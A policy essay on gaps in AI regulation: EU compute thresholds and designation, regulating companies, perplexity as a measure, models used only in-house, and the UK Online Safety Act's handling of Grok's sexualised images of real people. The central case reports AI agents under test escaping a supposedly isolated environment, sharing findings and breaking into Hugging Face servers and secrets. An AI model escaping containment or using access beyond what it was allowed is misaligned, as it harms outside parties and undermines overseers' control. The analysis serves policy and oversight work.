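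Recent progress may have been faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR analysed OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict the company's own code. Prediction error fell about seven times faster from early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Larger training runs may explain part of the acceleration, and the data come from one company, but they give no reason to expect a fixed compute threshold to become outdated more slowly than before.

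### Should the European line move up or down?

Better methods are a reason to lower a threshold aimed at a fixed danger, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute. But the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is supposed to identify the most advanced models of the day. As chips get cheaper and training runs grow, more models that are not among the most advanced cross it, which is a reason to raise it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* gives both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as grounds for adjusting the threshold, although they can justify opposite changes.

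France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, the journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, but the Commission still had not committed to changing it, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

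The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Raising it to 10²⁶ would match the other three laws and remove the presumption for the model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be reasonable if the Commission were also ready to include smaller models that proved dangerous. In California, the legislature has to make any change to the definitions in SB 53, but the Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update them. The department must consider how early a developer can know its status and whether outsiders can check it.

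### Designating a model by name

The Commission can already designate a general-purpose model for the upper tier regardless of its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It considers evidence such as test results, the quality of the training data, the tools the model can use and its number of users. Bommasani and colleagues note that 10,000 registered business users in the EU can count as evidence of high impact.

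The Commission could use this power to designate the distilled student with 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it performed as well as the best models. It could also consider whether a model becomes much more capable when given tools and more compute for each answer. Designation therefore addresses the weaknesses of compute as a measure better than anything else in the four laws, but it takes effect late. A developer has duties as soon as its model crosses the compute threshold, but under designation it has them only once the Commission informs it of the decision. By then, thousands of people may already have copies if the model is free to download.

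Designation also takes staff time, and the Commission has had other priorities. In 2026, it put off work on rules for the designation criteria, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission can still make designations because the Act already lists criteria, but developers have less guidance on how it would apply them.

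The Commission also needs to know which models to examine. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. The office had gained the power to enforce providers' duties three weeks earlier. In November, several campaign groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their proposal that the EU develop its own capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Without that capacity, the Commission might never notice a developer that reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that had used three times as much.

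### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers as companies would avoid many of these calculations. They discuss using a company's annual spending on AI research and development as one trigger. Once a company was in scope, its duties could cover its security, risk management and all its important models, so it would not escape them by distilling a model or moving computation from training to use.

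Spending on AI research is a better trigger than the revenue threshold in SB 53. It would cover a laboratory with billions from investors and no sales, and exclude a manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI. Accountants know how to check this spending, although companies would argue about which engineers count as AI researchers.

The proposal does less about cheap models from small companies. A small company that spent $10 million distilling a frontier model would fall below both a spending threshold and a compute threshold. This gap matters less if the most serious dangers appear first at the largest companies, because a rule on those companies would give regulators time to prepare before others catch up. The rule would still need a designation power, or something like it, to cover the companies that follow.

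#### Commitments by named companies

An agreement can avoid thresholds by applying only to those who sign it. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

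A company that has signed knows it is in scope, so the null compliance that Wright and colleagues found in New York should not arise. The public can also ask each company by name whether it has hired its auditor. However, a developer that did not sign has made no commitment, even if its model is more dangerous than any signatory's, and a signatory can abandon its commitment without breaking the law.

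The accord's title does not determine its scope either. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, and an order issued the same day as the accord told federal agencies to use the name without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's leaders have suggested a measure based on what a model can do rather than the resources used to build it. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

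Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the sum covers all N tokens. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, the same as guessing at random among four options each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

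Altman and Brockman proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set agreed limits on AI development. A law could also use it to decide which models are in scope. Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity threshold would account for better training methods. A model that predicted text as well as last year's best would get the same score even if it was trained with a tenth of the compute.

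Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That last effect would be a serious flaw in a legal threshold, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore make its model more dangerous without crossing the threshold.

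The test would also need a text that no developer had trained on, and a common unit of measurement, because models divide text into tokens differently. A regulator could solve both problems by keeping a secret collection of documents and scoring models per character. Developers still could not be sure of a model's score before training it. A company about to reserve 20,000 chips can calculate whether its training run will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, but it can only forecast the model's perplexity.

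## Models used only inside the company that built them

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, and had not told them to attack anyone outside the test. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had built for research and did not plan to release. A compute threshold can cover a model whether or not it is released, but under the EU's AI Act a developer's duties also depend on whether it has placed the model on the market.

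Developers commonly use a model before customers can. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, 2025). Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why internal use can be riskier than a public release. Staff may work with a version that complies with any request, and they can let it change the company's code or start new training runs, which no customer could do. Outsiders also have less information about internal use, because a released model leads to complaints, news stories and independent tests that a regulator can follow up.

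### What happened, and who knew

The agents were working on difficult cybersecurity tasks in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got out, shared what they had found with one another and searched other companies' systems for answers to the tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that they ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, which found no effect on its customers' data.

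| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Models in testing reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI repairs an internal service that the agents had disrupted, then restarts the tests | OpenAI's security team, which did not yet understand the wider problem |
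| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Not OpenAI, by its own account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates another alert and connects it to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and publishes its role | Everyone |

OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. But an "internal-only research model" had the "broadest confirmed role", according to the company's technical report, as quoted in Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026).

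Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the May and June warnings, which matter most for judging whether a regulator could have stepped in.

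### The case that the Act covers in-house models

The AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, including for their own use. For general-purpose AI models, it mentions only placing on the market. Read literally, the Act could give a company duties for a chatbot it builds for its own staff but none for the model inside it. The upper-tier duties, such as reporting serious incidents, all apply to the model.

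Pistillo works for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which summarises his legal memorandum in Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). The argument for covering internal models has three main steps:

1. A developer that gives its own staff a working AI system, such as a coding agent, has put that system into service.
2. A model needs a system around it for almost any serious internal use, because it has to have tools, permissions and a connection to the company's computers.
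3. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system that the provider puts into service. The duties for models then apply.

The first step requires the developer to use the system in the EU. A developer with engineers in Dublin who use the coding agent would meet this condition more easily than one whose staff all work in California. Apollo Research suggests that the law could cover companies outside the EU in other ways, for example if European staff use the system's output.

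Andrš takes a similar view of the Hugging Face case and warns companies not to assume that "what stays in-house stays out of scope". Whether the law covers in-house models will matter for more models as developers use AI to build newer AI, since a company could do much of that work with a model it never sells.

The third step is the weakest because it relies on a recital, which cannot create a duty by itself. Pistillo calls the whole matter an open question.

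#### The exception in the same recital

Recital 97 also contains the best argument against covering internal models. It says the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. On this reading, internal use is normally outside the Act, and the rule about building a model into a system mainly concerns systems that reach customers.

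A company must meet both conditions to qualify for the exception. A developer that uses an unreleased model to summarise staff meetings probably meets them. If it uses the model to rank applicants for its own vacancies, it doesn't qualify, because the ranking affects their rights. A model that writes most of the code for the company's next commercial product is harder to classify. The company could presumably write the code without it, but perhaps not quickly enough to compete.

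OpenAI's research model was not obviously essential to any product. The company uses cybersecurity tests to decide what safeguards its products need, but it could probably have kept selling them without this run. The Commission has a better argument under the condition about people's rights, because the agents obtained user credentials and a limited amount of private data.

However, if the model falls under the Act only because it affected someone's rights, OpenAI could not have known about its duties until after the break-in, and a duty to assess risks would have begun too late to prevent it. The condition makes more sense if it depends on whether the company could foresee an effect on people's rights. A company can foresee such an effect when it tests how well a model can hack with its safeguards weakened.

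### The two research exemptions

Even if the Act can apply to internal use, two exemptions may exclude research models. One of them, Article 2(8), excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. Lawyers disagree about when that period ends, and the Hugging Face case could depend on the answer.

| When the exemption ends | What this means for OpenAI's research model |
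|---|---|
| When customers first get the model | The Act never applied, because OpenAI did not release it |
| When the developer first uses the model for its own work | The Act applied only if OpenAI had used the model for something other than training and testing |
| When the model leaves the test environment | The Act applied from the moment of the escape |

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act's reporting rules probably did not cover the incident because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. Apollo Research supports the second reading. Uuk comes closest to the third, telling MLex (2026) that the Act does not create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

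The third reading has some basis in the text, since the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather data about a system. That definition fits a planned trial, such as a hospital trying a new diagnostic tool on a few wards, much better than it fits an accident.

The second reading fits the wording best, because Article 2(8) mentions putting into service as well as placing on the market, and a company can put a system into service for its own use. This reading would cover an internal coding agent that staff rely on every day. On the facts OpenAI has published, it would probably not cover the research model, because the agents escaped during training and evaluation, before the model was used for ordinary work. Apollo Research's argument is therefore stronger for most internal models than for the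 model whose agents escaped.

The second exemption, Article 2(6), covers models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. OpenAI calls its model a research model, which suggests that the exemption might apply. Apollo Research argues that the exemption is much narrower than it sounds, because the Act's recitals distinguish scientific research from research aimed at products. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction and limits scientific research to controlled work on a laboratory scale. Apollo's examples include models that researchers build to study how AI systems work internally, and one that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies.

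If the narrow reading is right, OpenAI would struggle to use this exemption, since it ran the tests partly to choose safeguards for products. Apollo Research accepts that the Commission might read the exemption more broadly and include very large projects, as long as they are truly scientific. A broad enough reading would let any developer keep a model outside the Act by calling it research and never selling it, although using the model even once for ordinary business would still end the exemption.

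The Commission might avoid these questions by linking the research model to one already on sale, since the Commission's guidelines count a provider's later work on a model as part of the original model. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol. If both came from the same original training run, the Commission could argue that they were versions of one model, which OpenAI had already released. This argument would not work if OpenAI trained the research model from scratch.

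### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties. The code allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

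Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this duty required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. Küsters thinks the duty probably did not apply to the Hugging Face incident.

Sol's involvement gives the Commission a simpler argument than Recital 97 does. Sol agents copied some private data hosted on Hugging Face into a public dataset. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market, the exemption for work before release no longer covered Sol, and OpenAI would have had to report what Sol did. The Commission could not make this argument if the research model had acted alone.

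OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and published its role the next day, so a five-day deadline would not have sped up disclosure. The missed opportunity came in May and June, when staff had seen agents reach the internet but nobody had yet suffered a serious breach. A duty to report serious incidents might not have covered those warning signs, even if the Act plainly applied to the model. The Next Web sees a similar problem with a German wiki that OpenAI's agents hijacked. OpenAI filed a report on that incident, but nobody has shown measurable harm, and it is unclear which duty the report was meant to satisfy.

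Data protection law fills part of the gap. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that the same reporting rules for personal data breaches apply when the attacker is an AI agent. But the main duty to notify the authority falls on whoever controls the personal data, usually the victim in an attack like this. A data protection authority could therefore learn from Hugging Face that an intruder had seen users' data without learning that OpenAI had been testing a model that could escape.

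### Three gaps that Kwon and Casper found beforehand

Six months before the incident, Kwon and Casper compared how the EU, California, New York and a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, treated internal use. They found some form of the same three gaps in all four.

- **Unclear scope.** A law may not make clear whether internal use triggers its duties, or where research ends and ordinary use begins. The federal proposal defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not cover a model that stayed inside.
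- **Assessments that go out of date.** A company may assess a model in January and then retrain it and give it new tools every day in February. Each change may look too small to require another assessment, although together they make the model much more capable.
- **Lack of information.** A regulator may have the power to demand a model's code and test results, but has no reason to ask if it does not know that the model exists.

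Kwon and Casper closely follow Apollo Research's interpretation of the EU's rules, so their agreement adds little independent support for it. Their more original point is that regulators get less information about models used only inside the company. Under the Code of Practice, a provider sends regulators a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly see a general description of how the company manages risk.

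The Hugging Face incident illustrates all three gaps. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covered the research model. OpenAI found that some kinds of misbehaviour had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, so an early assessment could have missed them. OpenAI's own staff saw the first signs of the incident.

### Internal use in California and New York

California's SB 53 avoids much of the European argument because it mentions internal use explicitly. Its developers' main public reports are still due only when they make a model available to someone else, but large developers also have to:

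- explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight;
- review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company;
- send the state confidential summaries of these assessments, normally every three months;
- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns.

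New York's RAISE Act copies most of this, and Kwon and Casper compare the two.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying developers | No registration | Large developers must register with the state and renew every two years |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline when life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who work on critical safety risks | None in the Act |

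Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer could decide for itself whether giving an unreleased model to 20 engineers for a month, or to 2,000 for a day, counts. The summaries also contain the company's conclusions without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in either law for checking those conclusions.

OpenAI is well above SB 53's revenue threshold. If the research model was also above the compute threshold, the law would have been more useful than the EU's rules for learning about risks inside the company. But a quarterly summary could easily have arrived too late, because only about six weeks passed between the first signs in late May and the break-in.

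The law might not have required an incident report either. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of these at Hugging Face. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

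OpenAI could dispute whether its agents had deceived anyone, or whether their behaviour showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Its argument about the test itself would be weaker, because the test was designed to measure hacking inside a closed environment rather than to provoke an escape. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) treats the case as a reason to create better requirements for sharing information. A law can therefore mention internal use without requiring companies to report incidents that occur during it.

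### The AI Office and its first requests

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But Commission officials told Reuters that OpenAI had informed them before the incident became public, as Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They said Anthropic had done the same for a separate case, in which its models hacked three companies during tests. Both accounts may be true, since the Commission may not have passed on a private briefing to members of Parliament. Neither account suggests that anyone in Brussels knew about the warnings in May.

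The AI Office could do little about it at the time, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office can now demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and require providers to reduce risks. It can also impose fines, including for refusing to supply information, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

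The extent of these powers is also disputed. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict a model from the European market and that fines are its strongest tool. Stan writes that it can restrict access. The Act supports Stan, because Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses can be fined. But Scannell is right in practice, since officials cannot remove a model that people have already downloaded. A withdrawal also achieves nothing if the dangerous model was never on the market.

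The unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 staff, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Five members of Parliament warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August to more than 30 companies worldwide, according to MLex. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the companies and did not send requests to some developers with which it was already in close dialogue. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, later said that the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *AI must remain under human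 direction* (2026) reports that the security questions include whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

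These requests partly overcome the information problem that Kwon and Casper describe. OpenAI and Anthropic sell other models in Europe, so the AI Office already has reason to deal with them and can ask how they contain their experiments. It would find this much harder with a company that built models only for its own use. If the Act does not cover an internal model, the developer also has no duty to notify the Commission when the model crosses the compute threshold. The office would then depend on leaks or on its new confidential channel for whistleblowers, which 高 (2026) describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

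The Commission has not adopted a general rule on internal use. It told MLex in September that the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic carried out "might" count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty. He wants the Commission to explain how it reads the research exemption, and thinks lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption proved too broad.

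### Should the law cover testing?

Lawmakers had good reasons to exempt research. A developer has to test whether a model can hack before deciding what safeguards the model needs, and the test may give a misleading result if the safeguards are already on. If every experiment triggered all the duties that apply to a released model, some developers would test less or delay tests that might reveal problems. University groups would have even more trouble complying.

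These reasons do not justify leaving dangerous tests unregulated. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies in the United States must submit their trial plans to the regulator before testing on people, long before they have anything to sell. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the incident evidence of a "huge blind spot in AI policy".

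The AI Kill Switch Act, which two representatives introduced in the US Congress within days of OpenAI's disclosure, would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down any model that cost at least $100 million to train. As The Next Web describes the bill, the duty depends on the cost of training, so a developer could not avoid it simply by keeping a model in-house. But the ability to shut down a model helps only if someone uses it, and OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the alert on 27 June.

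A more precise rule would require a developer to contain tests of dangerous abilities and to report within five days if a model escaped, even if it had harmed no one. If this rule had applied to OpenAI when its staff noticed the unauthorised internet access in late May, the AI Office could have had a report more than a month before the break-in. The rule would need to define an escape carefully, because if it included every minor failure of a test environment, the 36 people in the evaluation unit might miss the report that mattered.

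## The Grok chatbot and the UK Online Safety Act

The EU's AI Act may not cover a model used only within the company that built it. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 has a similar weakness with images that stay in a chat, because its duties depend on how content reaches people.

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded. People can use it through its account on X, a social network in the same group, or through a separate app and website. In late 2025, users began asking Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images, and many of the results appeared on X.

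Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January 2026. A week later it opened a formal investigation into whether X had done enough to assess and reduce the risk of such images spreading, and to take them down quickly. But in a statement on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It was still considering whether xAI had broken the rule on age checks for pornography.

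### Which services the Act covers

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists three kinds of service that have duties under the Act:

- **User-to-user services** let people share content with one another, as social media sites do.
- **Search services** let people search more than one website or database.
- **Services that publish pornography** must use highly effective age checks to keep children out.

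User-to-user and search services have had duties about illegal content since March 2025, according to Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*. They must assess and reduce the risk of illegal activity on their service, and have systems for removing illegal content. They must also take proactive measures against "priority offences", such as terrorism and child sexual abuse. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports a minister as saying that the maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

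A chatbot is outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Many chatbots fail at least one of these conditions, so their providers have some duties. But the duties about illegal content apply only to content that users share with each other or encounter in or via search results. Although Grok can search the web, this does not bring every image it makes into scope, so lawyers have to classify the individual output as well as the service.

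### The same image by three routes

If a man uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks Grok to remove her clothes, the company's duties under the Online Safety Act depend on what happens before and after Grok makes the image.

| What happens | How the image is classified | The company's duties |
|---|---|---|
| The man posts the image on X | User-generated content, the same as if he had made it by hand | Assess and reduce the risk of such images, and remove them quickly |
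| He makes it in a private chat, without a web search, and keeps it | Neither user-generated nor search content | None for illegal content; age checks if the image is pornographic |
| Grok searches the web for photographs of her before making it | Possibly search content | If so, reduce the risk of users encountering illegal content through search |

The age checks in the second case would stop children from seeing the image, but they would not protect the colleague, because an adult who passed the check could make any number of images of her without xAI breaching the Act.

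The third case is uncertain. Ofcom says that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally out of scope, but this does not settle how much a search must contribute before an image is in scope. If Grok finds the colleague's holiday photographs and alters one, Ofcom could argue that the man encountered the result through a search. That argument would be much weaker if Grok had only looked up a beach for the background. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* records a complaint in the House of Lords that some companies considered generative AI a search service while others argued that it was not.

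The colleague suffers much the same intrusion whether or not Grok searched the web. The Act deals poorly with this intrusion because lawmakers designed it mainly to protect people from content they encounter online. On X, that protection also helps the colleague, since removing the image stops other people from seeing it. In a private chat, however, only the man who asked for the image encounters it. The same gap would therefore arise with any chatbot that made harmful material about someone who was not using it.

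Lawmakers do not seem to have meant to leave some chatbots unregulated. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) attributes the lack of regulation to "certain technicalities of the way that the service operates". But the Act became law almost eleven months after ChatGPT's release, and the government knew about the problem before the Grok images caused a scandal. In November 2025, a member of the Lords asked how the Act applied to chatbot conversations without a web search. The government's answer described the chatbots that were covered, which were those that let users share content or that search live websites (Lloyd, 2025, *Internet*). On 10 December, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asked lawmakers to point out any gaps in the Act (Hersey, 2025, *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps*). Ofcom published its list of exempt chatbots eight days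 later.

### Other laws that applied to Grok

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so the office did not need to show that anyone had shared the altered version or that Grok had searched the web. According to Ofcom's February statement, the investigation covers both the development and deployment of Grok, including whether the companies had adequate safeguards against harmful images.

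This made data protection law the closest substitute for the powers Ofcom lacked. It let a regulator ask xAI directly why its chatbot had complied with such requests. But data protection law applies only to personal data, and a realistic sexual image of a child who does not exist may contain none, even though possessing it is a crime.

Criminal law covered some of the images from the start. It was already illegal to possess sexual images of children, whether real or artificial, and to share an intimate image of anyone without their consent. Creating an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or asking someone to create one, became illegal only on 6 February 2026. Before then, the man who made an image of his colleague and kept it might have committed no offence. Extending the illegal content duties to Grok in January would therefore not by itself have covered every private image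 of an adult.

Since 6 February, the man can be prosecuted even if the image never leaves his phone. However, the offence is aimed at the person who creates or requests the image, and does not give xAI a general duty to stop others from doing so. The police would also need to learn about the image, but the colleague can't report something she has never seen, and no other person took part in the man's conversation with the chatbot.

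The European Commission began an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from the design of their services, including gender-based violence and threats to fundamental rights. The Commission can therefore consider images that are lawful but degrading, such as some that put a woman in a bikini, whereas Ofcom's powers to protect adults on X mainly concern illegal content. But the Digital Services Act also covers platforms and search engines, so it does not obviously apply to a private chat in the standalone app, and the Commission has no authority in the UK.

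Together these laws left a smaller gap than Ofcom's statement might suggest. However, they did not impose a general duty on chatbot companies to assess and prevent illegal output, with a specialist regulator to check their work before a scandal.

Such a regulator might also have found out sooner. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that nobody at Ofcom had at first understood what Grok was doing with these images: "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Ofcom learned of the problem because so many of the images were on X. If users had kept them private, or had used a chatbot from a company with no social network, Ofcom might have had no public evidence to prompt an investigation.

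### Parliament gives ministers a power

On 16 February, the government promised to bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) describes the announcement as a response to pressure over the misuse of AI tools. Ministers added the change to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already in its later stages.

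The House of Lords wanted to go further, and on 18 March it voted to make it a criminal offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produced certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred regulation. The law firm Clyde & Co says in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the final Act contains both a chatbot offence and the government's power to regulate. Ministers have relied on that power when explaining how they will deal with unregulated chatbots.

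The bill became law on 29 April. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content and of people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. Regulations on the second risk could help the colleague, because they could cover what someone does with the chatbot and not only what its users see.

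The power covers any "AI service", defined as any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service. Ministers could require these services to assess risks, prevent or remove illegal content, and report child sexual abuse material. They could also give Ofcom powers to demand information and impose fines. The section has been in force since April, but it imposes none of these duties itself. Ministers first have to write regulations, and Parliament has to approve them.

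Some news coverage missed this distinction. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reported that chatbots such as Grok were now required to protect users from illegal content. In a written answer in June, UK Parliament's *Internet* (2026), the government said more cautiously that it was using the new powers to bring unregulated chatbots into scope.

On 16 November, the online safety minister still described the Act's duties as falling on user-to-user and search services (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). The government does not appear to have put draft regulations on chatbots before Parliament by early December. If it does not do so before 31 December 2026, it must give Parliament a progress report.

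Other parts of the new Act deal with the images more directly. Platforms must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report and prevent people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The Act also criminalises "nudification" tools, which make people in photographs appear naked. The removal rule helps if the man posts the image on X, but not if he keeps it to himself. The ban on tools is easier to apply to an app that exists only to undress people than to a chatbot that also writes essays and draws birthday cards.

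### Nine months into the investigation of X

Ofcom (2026) published an update on 14 October, nine months after it began investigating X. The News International reported in *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) that the investigation had entered a new phase, in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties to protect people from illegal content.

Ofcom had found that some people could still see pornography on X without verifying their age. The company then changed its systems, and Ofcom narrowed the rest of the investigation to illegal content and X's handling of reports and complaints. The update also disclosed new restrictions on Grok. The News International, citing Reuters, reports that Grok was still producing sexualised images even when users said the person had not consented, but it does not make clear who established this or when.

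X is plainly a user-to-user service, so the Act's scope does not explain why Ofcom had still not made a final decision about it. Some of the delay comes from fair procedure, which requires Ofcom to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision if it finds a breach, and consider the company's response. Ofcom warned in February that investigations typically take months.

Several people who helped create the Act think Ofcom is also too cautious. Jeremy Wright, a former minister responsible for the policy, told a Lords committee in November that "the Act allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take" (Communications and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Cheshire defends Ofcom on the grounds that it had to write codes of practice before it could enforce them, and that it faces the platforms' large legal teams.

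Wright also defended the Act's use of general duties, arguing that a list of specific rules would soon be out of date. The Grok case partly supports this, because the duties covered AI images on X without an amendment. But the Act uses fixed categories to decide who has those duties, and the categories became outdated. A bolder Ofcom might have finished its case against X sooner, but it still could not have applied the illegal content duties to a private chat.

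The investigation of X may have helped indirectly, since the same group controls the social network and the chatbot. Investigating a social network would not help with a chatbot run by an independent company.

### The European ban

The EU chose a narrower remedy. In July 2026, lawmakers adopted amendments to the AI Act banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban has applied since 2 December. Its scope depends on the type of output, so it applies whether a user posts the image, keeps it or asks Grok to search the web first.

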